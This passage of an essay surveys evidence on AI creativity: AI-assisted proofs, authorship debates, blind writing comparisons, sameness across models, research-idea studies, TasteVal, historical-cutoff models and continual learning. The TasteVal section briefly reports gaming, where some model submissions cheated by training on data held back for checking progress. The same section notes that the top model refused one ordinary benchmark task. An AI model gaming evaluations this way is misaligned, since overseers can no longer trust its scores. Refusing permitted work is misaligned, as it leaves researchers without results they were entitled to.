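Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives the best evidence on this question. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which the task is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's approach is to construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. For example, $(x-3)^2$ is zero "twice" at $x = 3$, which mathematicians express by saying that the root has multiplicity 2. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, counted with multiplicity. If it has multiplicity at least $m$ at each of $N$ solutions, then

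$$N m \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

A polynomial of degree 100 with multiplicity 10 at each solution would prove that there are no more than ten solutions.

This does not carry over directly to the whole numbers. The usual test for multiplicity is to differentiate the polynomial and check whether the result is still zero, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 7. Alpöge writes that multiplicity over the whole numbers would correspond to "something like differentiating whole numbers".

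He describes his part as directing the work. He had Claude work with him to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a "toy" setting, and he found the right situation in which to try this on the real problem. New ideas from Fourier analysis in the toy setting then led them to consider "theta lifts", standard constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Applying many theta lifts in a chain could serve the same purpose as multiplicity.

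Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. He expected this line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He wrote that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge chose the analogy, and Claude contributed many of the steps that made it work, some of which astonished him. This agrees with the judgement in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he wrote from memory while very excited, so his division of the credit is not a neutral record. It also leaves out OpenAI, a competitor whose model may have supplied an idea the proof builds on. His timeline of the discovery begins on 6 October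 with OpenAI's announcement of a result on a "Stepanov determinant".

Alpöge says that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that they had the arguments before they used Lean. Lean made the result believable, but nothing in his description indicates that it helped find the central ideas. It could still have caught errors during the formalisation, and a proof checker may have helped to train Claude.

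#### No readable account yet

An expert who read the note told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously. Two days after the announcement, KIberblick wrote that nobody had yet understood the proof. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it enormously.

This work has begun. The Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. To award its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Verification in Lean does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

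### Who deserves the credit

Similar arguments followed OpenAI's September announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) write in *After Math* that the announcement started a debate over how much of the result was due to people and how much to machines. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, also with heavy use of AI.

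The names on a paper don't settle such debates. OpenAI signs its mathematical results with the company's name, while Anthropic has listed Claude as the author. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration that thousands of mathematicians have signed, pointed out that authorship used to combine several things, including having the idea, writing the text and taking responsibility for mistakes. A language model can have the idea and write the text without taking responsibility for mistakes.

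Sometimes even the people involved can't say who had the idea. Vakil and two colleagues were studying the ways to place a sphere inside certain geometric spaces, and asked a system based on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case. Its proof revealed a structure they had not noticed, which showed them how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument and the system filled in the details. Vakil asked whether the idea was due to them or to the model.

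Gowers thought no human should get credit for the model's solution to the unit distance conjecture, even though the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". People also credit each other for new theorems, although nearly every theorem relies on earlier ones.

### Discoveries that nobody asked for

People chose almost all of these problems, so the solutions give little evidence that a model can recognise a worthwhile question. Two cases come closer to showing that it can.

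In October 2025 five mathematicians were studying the ways to reorder a deck of cards. They linked two orderings in a network whenever swapping two cards turns one into the other. For three cards, the orderings that lie between 213 and 321 are 231 and 312, and the four form a square. In larger decks, the part of the network between two orderings can be extremely complicated. The team used AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search system, to search for pairs of orderings that made one measure of this complexity as large as possible.

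AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The team studied the short version and found that it built hypercubes, the equivalents of squares and cubes in higher dimensions. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for hypercubes, and Ellenberg's colleague Geordie Williamson said the structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years. The evaluator's scores guided the search to the program, but it was the mathematicians who recognised the structure in it.

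Claude did more of the recognising in August. Anthropic describes Claude's partial result on the zeta function as an "unintended byproduct" of the attempt on the full hypothesis. Claude offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined how the work related to earlier results. A model that can abandon its assigned target and report something else of value has at least some of the judgement needed to choose problems. However, the new result was about the same function, so Claude's new question was close to the one it had been assigned.

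### The results by kind of creativity

Boden's categories help to show what the models contributed, although the boundaries are vague and experts have not fully digested the later proofs.

| Result | Role of the checker | Kind of creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercubes among card orderings | Scores guided the search | Exploratory |
| Unit distance counterexample | No reported role in the search | Combinational |
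| Colouring result, August | Lean certified the proof | Mainly exploratory |
| No zeros above ⅞, October | Lean certified the proof | Combinational |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Lean certified the proof | Combinational, perhaps transformational |

The October proof about zeros is combinational because, according to the paper, it makes two existing methods of comparison compatible. However, it also introduces a new sieve, a tool for isolating primes. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, but the paper astonished other mathematicians. Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis.

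The proof of the full hypothesis also combines known techniques, including Stepanov's argument and theta lifts. But finding a substitute for multiplicity among the whole numbers would be a change of rule, like Bombelli's use of $\sqrt{-1}$, if the chain of theta lifts turns out to let mathematicians treat whole numbers as though they could differentiate them. Alpöge writes that the ideas in the toy setting led "us" to the chain, so Claude could get only part of the credit.

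### The case that models only recombine

Critics did not deny that the summer's results were impressive. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* sorted them into counterexamples and novel uses of known techniques, and concluded that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. Mathematicians often make progress by working out which objects are central to a question and building a theory of them. The essay described AI as weak at this, but it also called choosing a direction and discovering an unexpected connection forms of creativity.

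In an August blog post, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) suggests that models should do best on problems where the right method is to try many ideas until one works, because they know a great deal of mathematics and can make a huge number of attempts. He noticed that experts were often amazed by an AI solution, then realised that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

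Gowers thought that models still lacked a good "nose", the ability to tell whether an approach is getting anywhere. If a proof takes 12 steps and each step offers ten plausible choices, there are a trillion paths to search. A mathematician who can reject eight of the ten choices at each step has only 4,096 left. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often got the reply that his question had been reduced to a narrower one. These replies sounded promising until five of them had led to no real progress.

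Gowers saw two reasons why more training of the same kind might not help. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, so models rarely see examples of a bad direction. And a system that can search widely has little need to learn to search well. He suggested penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends. He also proposed testing weaker models that had been partly shielded from the literature, since nobody can otherwise tell whether a model came up with a deep idea itself or found one already published.

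### Replies from mathematicians

Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose work is used in two of OpenAI's October solutions, called both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The model used that trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". The model was recombining existing ideas, but Sauer also works this way. By his account, mathematicians generally have only a few tricks and apply them skilfully again and again.

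The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, goes further and credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas". He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood those ideas could do all sorts of new things with them. But he made this prediction when the papers were a few days old.

Counterexamples now make up a minority of AI results in mathematics. They accounted for only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 per cent, although in August Gowers could say that nearly all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter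 of human results over the past decade.

The count includes problems that AI solved alone and problems that people solved with heavy use of AI, so it measures what people and AI can do together. It also depends on what counts as a counterexample, which Gowers showed is surprisingly hard to define. The theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes has much the same logical form as a famous 1981 result that mathematicians regard as an example. Still, counterexamples would have to make up far more than a fifth of the AI solutions to support the idea that models can only search for exceptions.

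None of this refutes the narrower criticism that models do not build theories, since even a famous and difficult theorem may need no new concept. But much of the criticism dates from August. It included the Riemann hypothesis among the problems AI had tried and failed to solve, and a proof followed within three months.

### Gowers's test for a new and surprising method

Gowers ended his August post by saying he would accept that models have reached human level on a much wider range of problems if they start to prove theorems by "new and surprising" methods. These methods should be difficult to stumble on by accident but seem beautiful and natural with hindsight.

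His example is the cap-set problem, on which FunSearch later set a record by finding a larger set. The famous 2016 result instead lowered the upper limit on the size of a cap set in $n$ dimensions, from slightly less than $3^n$ to about $2.76^n$. Gowers recalls that the new bound was far stronger than the old ones, that the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and that people then rushed to learn what else it could do.

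The October result about zeros meets the first of these conditions, because it excluded zeros from a wide strip and nobody had previously excluded them from a strip of any width. It also led to further work, including four papers in the same release that cite it, though the same model wrote them, and at least one follow-up elsewhere. But the paper makes two existing methods compatible, which is not obviously an utterly different method.

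The proof of the full hypothesis is a better candidate. It reached the best possible bound, and nobody would find a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts by luck and then build a valid proof around it. Alpöge also reacted to Claude's suggestion as one might to a creative idea. He was astonished, and then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a 2016 move by the program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to expert players until they saw how good it was.

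But number theorists can't yet follow this proof the way those players could follow the rest of the game. On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao's (2026) *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* listed three new results from most to least "digested", with the Riemann hypothesis last. The first result, that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down, already had a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version.

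Tao had warned in September that AI might solve a problem in a way that spoils it as a source of further advances. He gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers already know how to simulate fluids, so the main benefit of a solution would be the ideas that mathematicians develop while finding it. A correct proof that nobody understands would not provide those ideas.

No result clearly meets Gowers's test as of early December 2026. The Riemann proof could still pass, because nobody can judge whether its method seems natural with hindsight until someone explains it. The explanation may instead show that the surprising steps were already in the literature. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicted in August that people would argue over this for any candidate. The most convincing evidence would be number theorists using the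 chain of theta lifts on problems that Alpöge and Claude never considered.

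## Writing, ideas and research choices without an automatic checker

In 2023 Goertzel used a beat poem to illustrate the "banality and lack of fundamental creativity" he saw in language models. The models of that time are obsolete, and one poem is little evidence about language models in general. But nobody can settle the question of their creativity the way Lean settled whether the Riemann proof was valid, because no program can reliably tell a good poem from a bad one.

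The lack of an automatic checker limits what hybrids can do, as well as how well anyone can assess them. Thousands of bad proposals do little harm if a checker can reject them quickly. If people have to read every poem or carry out every research idea, the model gets far fewer tries, and reinforcement learning gets much less feedback.

### What can stand in for a checker

Developers often use a learned judge instead, which is either a language model told to rate the work or a network trained on people's ratings. Suppose the judge gives each proposal a score $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the judge's error. If both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the error has nothing to do with the quality, then the expected quality of a proposal with score $s$ is

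$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

Measured in standard deviations of quality, the winner among 1,000 proposals will score about 4.6 on average, but half of that is the judge's error, and its true quality will be only about 2.3. A perfect judge would have picked one at about 3.2. Searching still helps, since the average proposal has a quality of zero. A consistent bias in the judge makes the result worse. If the judge always overrates ornate prose, a longer search will mostly find more ornate prose.

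Averaging people's ratings can also favour the typical. Suppose ten readers all give one poem 6 out of 10, while another poem gets 9 from half of them and 2 from the rest. The first poem wins by 6 to 5.5, although half the readers preferred the second. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Learned judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. In science, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers of papers focus too much on technical validity and attend less to novelty than expert reviewers do.

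Anthropic built a test of how well a judge's preferences match those of experienced researchers. The test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, but estimates that other researchers still choose the test's preferred answer only 77 per cent of the time. Selecting for agreement makes the answers more reliable, but it leaves out proposals that divide experts, which may include some of the most original.

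Simulations and laboratory tests measure results rather than opinions. A search can still exploit whatever a simulation leaves out, so a wing that performs very well in a simulation without ice may be dangerous on a real aircraft. Laboratory tests are harder to exploit but much slower, which favours ideas that are quick to test. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that earlier projects had carried out only one or two AI-generated ideas each, too few to judge how good such ideas usually are.

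### Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

The best evidence on short pieces of writing comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked writers trained in American master's programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which specified the content in detail. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned (further trained) ChatGPT on that author's complete works.

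Readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. There were 28 expert readers with the same kind of writing degree and 516 general readers with a college education, who made 10,920 judgements in all. The researchers report odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the odds ratio is

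$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The squaring makes the preferences look larger than they are. For example, when judging the quality of prompted AI writing, the experts chose the AI excerpt about 27 per cent of the time, but the odds ratio of 0.13 looks like a preference of nearly eight to one for the human writers. The table gives all the odds ratios converted to percentages in this way.

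| Share of choices that favoured AI | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict, apparently by removing clichés and other habits of AI prose. A detection program identified 97 per cent of the ordinary AI excerpts as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author. So predicting text does not inevitably produce the banality that Goertzel complained about. His own experiments with song lyrics also suggested this.

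However, the fine-tuned models reproduced existing styles in passages whose content someone else had specified. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity at most. The human writers had the same assignment, so the comparison does not show whether the models or the writers could invent a style worth imitating.

It also shows that people can be poor checkers. When expert readers compared the quality of the ordinary AI excerpts with the human ones, their agreement with each other scored 0.41, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. General readers scored 0.08. They clearly preferred the AI excerpts on average, but one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation, but it shows the effect of combining votes. When the majority decided each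 comparison, experts preferred the human excerpt for quality 82.7 per cent of the time.

Human writers do better in two studies of other kinds of text. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. When they read closely, passage by passage, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgements, or 68 per cent. When they read for the experience, 19 of 30 preferred it, which could be chance. They had trouble telling the human translation from the AI one. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) compared scripts based on novels, and its five readers preferred human scripts to generated ones, most often because of the dialogue. These studies don't test whether a model can sustain an original story, because translators and adapters start with someone else's. But they suggest caution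 about extending a result from 450 words to a whole book.

Critics may also mark AI writing down because they know an AI wrote it. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested this by giving readers a short story labelled as written by a person, labelled as written by an AI, or with no label. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Prejudice against AI may therefore be a smaller problem than critics' dependence on a few examples.

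### Sameness within and between models

A poem may be good and still be the poem that everyone else received. Jiang and colleagues investigated this by giving more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. They used an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists $a$ and $b$ for each pair of answers by cosine similarity:

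$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Texts with closely related meanings score near 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of randomly chosen answers, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but such answers are usually about different subjects. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of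 these pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

They also asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors about time each, and a language model sorted the 750 answers by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. Some answers offered a menu of several metaphors, but 617 settled on one. To measure the variety of these, the researchers calculated the effective number of comparisons from the share $p_i$ that each one had:

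$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

This number would be ten if answers were spread evenly over ten comparisons. It was 1.86, so the models' answers varied slightly less than if they had chosen between two metaphors by coin toss, which would give 2. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither team knows how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

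A hybrid's search is less efficient when the model's suggestions are similar. Calculations of how much repeated tries help assume that each try is independent, but 50 versions of the river metaphor are closer to one try than to 50. Using several models does not help much if they all suggest that same metaphor.

Jiang and colleagues found that changing how the software picks tokens made little difference. Changing the prompt had more effect when Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would write and do something else. Among answers with a clear main idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 35, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. They mention similar evidence from an earlier benchmark, apparently NoveltyBench, which uses a trained classifier to decide whether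 answers are really distinct. A general instruction to be novel was only marginally effective on that benchmark.

Giving a model specific material seems to work better than asking it to be original. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) generated fiction from complex prompts that included individual biographies, and found it more varied than human fiction in the same genres, again measured by embeddings. Some of that variety came from the biographies rather than the model. Embeddings also don't measure whether an unusual story is good.

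### Research ideas before and after the work

Research ideas have an advantage over poems, because someone can carry them out. In an earlier study, Si and colleagues had experts rate ideas for research on language models without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written each one. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts judged its ideas more novel than those of human researchers, and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

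Si and colleagues then tested whether the AI system's ideas led to better research. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, keeping the idea's central method unchanged, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

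| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and finished slightly behind the human ones, though with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance. Their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, and that gap was statistically significant on all four measures. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the larger fall, since reviewers rated both groups about equally for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers followed the original idea.

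Reviewers have to guess from a written proposal whether the method will work, but they can look at the results once the project is finished. The novelty scores are harder to explain, because a result shouldn't make an idea less new. Perhaps some of the AI ideas sounded more distinctive in a proposal than they were in practice.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the study doesn't show how good their ideas are. Its evidence about human judgement is less dated. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and excitement scores for the AI ideas were moderately negatively correlated. A system trained to produce proposals that excite experts might therefore learn to write exciting proposals instead of finding good ideas. Training it on the results of experiments would be better, but each result in this study took a researcher more than 100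 hours.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Experiments in AI research are often cheaper because a program can run them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this to measure how well a model chooses its next experiment. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each, a researcher tries to get the highest possible score with 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

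To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, they split the work between two agents:

1. The Researcher, which is the model under test or a human expert, describes an experiment in words.
2. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results.
3. The Researcher interprets the report and chooses the next experiment, until the time runs out.
4. A hidden set of data determines the final score, so the Researcher can't simply tune its answer to the data it has seen.

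Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. They defined a model's efficiency by how much computing time $C$ it needed to reach the same score as the expert:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

A model that needed 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 would have $M = 2$. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven of the tasks, having refused to do one. An average run cost $282, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

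This is strong evidence that a language model can use the results of its experiments to choose better ones. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The strongest experts measured how much a result varied by chance before they trusted a small improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

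TasteVal's tasks are much more orderly than most research because each has a clear score that takes only minutes to calculate. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the practice data, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so we also don't know how much worse they would have done.

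Models can also cheat to raise a score. Some submissions broke the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking progress. An auditing program found no such cheating in the final submissions of the newest models. The designers attribute this partly to careful prompts and tasks.

Another language model then searched the literature to judge how original the submissions were. It sorted 540 of them into four classes: tuning a known method, combining known methods, changing the structure of one, or inventing a new component. None of the 540 contained an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this result may support Goertzel less than it seems to. Of the experts' submissions, 20 per cent tuned a known method, 72 per cent combined several and 8 per cent changed the structure of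 one. Claude Opus 5.5 outdid the experts at the same kind of research, on tasks that apparently didn't require more originality.

The largest omission is the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn consider this part of "research taste", along with designing and interpreting experiments, but they gave every participant a fixed problem. A system with excellent experimental judgement could still choose questions that nobody needs answered.

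### Rediscovering general relativity

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether a model can make a major discovery. Developers would train the model only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Physicists have already tested the theory, so researchers could compare the model's answer with it instead of waiting decades to see whether a new idea was any good.

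Several people have built small models with earlier or later cut-off dates. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built the Machina Mirabilis series, which includes *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla took a model whose text stopped at 1900 and described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. But it didn't develop the thought, and most of its answers failed. It usually imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the ideas.

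Hla also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. This was a large hint, because finding this comparison was one of Einstein's main steps towards general relativity. A similar problem affects *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a version that Hla trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. Only someone who knows the later physics can pick out those observations from all the small discrepancies that turned out not to matter.

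Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is also hard. According to the description of one of Hla's stricter models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version included some text from after 1900. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, and calls such models "contamination-free by construction". But Zhang Jiaxin reports that this model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, because archives contain wrong dates and digitised documents get mixed up. A model could therefore appear to discover a theory that was already in its training text.

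Levine and colleagues did find that their models could handle some unfamiliar tasks. After seeing a few Python programs, models trained only on text from before digital computers could solve some simple programming problems within 100 tries. Learning a new notation from examples is much easier than inventing a theory. But the models were also less than a tenth of the size of GPT-3, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current system would do under the same restrictions. There may be too little old text to train a larger model and find out.

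Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that size is the problem. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws consequences from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many cases, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain an observation. Einstein could not have relied on induction, because he had too little experimental data, or on deduction, because nobody can deduce a theory's premises from the theory itself. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it is "structurally incapable" of making the jump to the assumptions themselves. He thinks an AI system would need a realistic model of the physical world, in which it could imagine something like Einstein's elevator and then turn it into mathematics.

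This is consistent with Goertzel's view that a proof checker would help with the wrong half of the work. But it rests on one historical case, and Einstein's lack of data doesn't show that a language model can't propose hypotheses. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planetary orbits experiment, shares some of Zahavy's doubts, yet he told Nature that the solution to Erdős's unit distance problem was a real conceptual advance. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Mullainathan thought the model had introduced some small new abstractions while solving it, though it still relied on ideas from the literature.

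As a test of general intelligence, Hassabis's proposal is much more informative if a model passes than if it fails. Almost no physicist working in 1911 would have passed, though they were generally intelligent. The result would also depend heavily on the cut-off date. Einstein had the idea behind his elevator thought experiment in 1907, and in 1911 he published a prediction that gravity bends light, so a model trained on everything published through 1911 would start with part of general relativity. Moving the date back to 1906 would remove those clues, but also Hermann Minkowski's 1908 description of space and time as a single geometry, which Einstein himself needed to finish the theory.

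## Learning after training, lasting memory and self-chosen goals

Einstein took eight years to get from his elevator thought experiment to general relativity. He learned a kind of geometry that was new to him, remembered which approaches had failed, and worked on a question that nobody had set him. Critics say a language model couldn't work like this, because it doesn't keep learning after training, has no lasting memory of its own and pursues only the goals that people give it. Some add that it doesn't understand the physical world. The claim about hybrids depends partly on whether creative work needs what is missing and, if so, whether a module can supply it.

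### Frozen parameters and catastrophic forgetting

Developers normally fix a model's parameters before they release it. The model can still use new information in its context, the text it is currently reading, but it retains none of that information once the text is gone. In continual learning, a model keeps what it learns from experience after its main training, without losing earlier skills.

The obvious approach is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters. But this changes parameters that older knowledge also depends on. A network with only two parameters is enough to show the problem:

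$$\hat y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both 1, so the network correctly outputs 2 when the input is (1, 1). It now has to learn to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Training on this example raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $w_2$ has no effect on the output when $x_2$ is zero. The network then gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one.

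The network could have fit both examples, since $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would give the right answer each time. Training on both examples together would find those values, but training on the new one alone does not favor them over other values that fit it. A developer can't repeat all of a language model's training every time a user corrects a mistake.

According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers demonstrated this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that it still affects large language models, whereas people usually forget gradually. In the interview with Shapira, Goertzel said that scaling up the standard learning algorithm would not fix it. He thinks an AGI needs a better one that lets it learn and act at the same time.

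### Four ways to keep what a model learns

| Method | What changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model reads | Limited space, and the model must process it again each time |
| Outside memory | Notes, files or a database | The system must find the right note and discard outdated ones |
| Test-time training | Some parameters, adjusted to the current input | Many versions reset the parameters afterwards |
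| Lasting parameter updates | The model itself | Cost, and forgetting |

Long context and outside memory do not change the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that ChatGPT recalls a user's name by looking up stored information. Test-time training does change the model, by training it on a small exercise made from the input, such as predicting parts of that input.

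*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems benefit from experience. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

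Each system did the tasks with and without access to its earlier experience. The score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has captured a quarter of the possible gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, capturing 25.4 per cent with its full history in its context, compared with 18.2 per cent when it had a notepad instead. Systems often held on to early mistakes even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

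Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is mostly right, but one such system, Mem0, performed as well as plain context at the same cost when both used GPT-5.4. Most tasks had only a few dozen problems, so the history was fairly manageable, and the tests didn't include parameter updates.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared two ways for a model to learn while in use: adding information to its context and updating its parameters. They gave a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in a particular software library. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task. Its average success rate was 28.8 per cent without experience and 49.4 per cent with records of earlier attempts in its context. Also updating its parameters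 through reinforcement learning raised the rate to 51.6 per cent.

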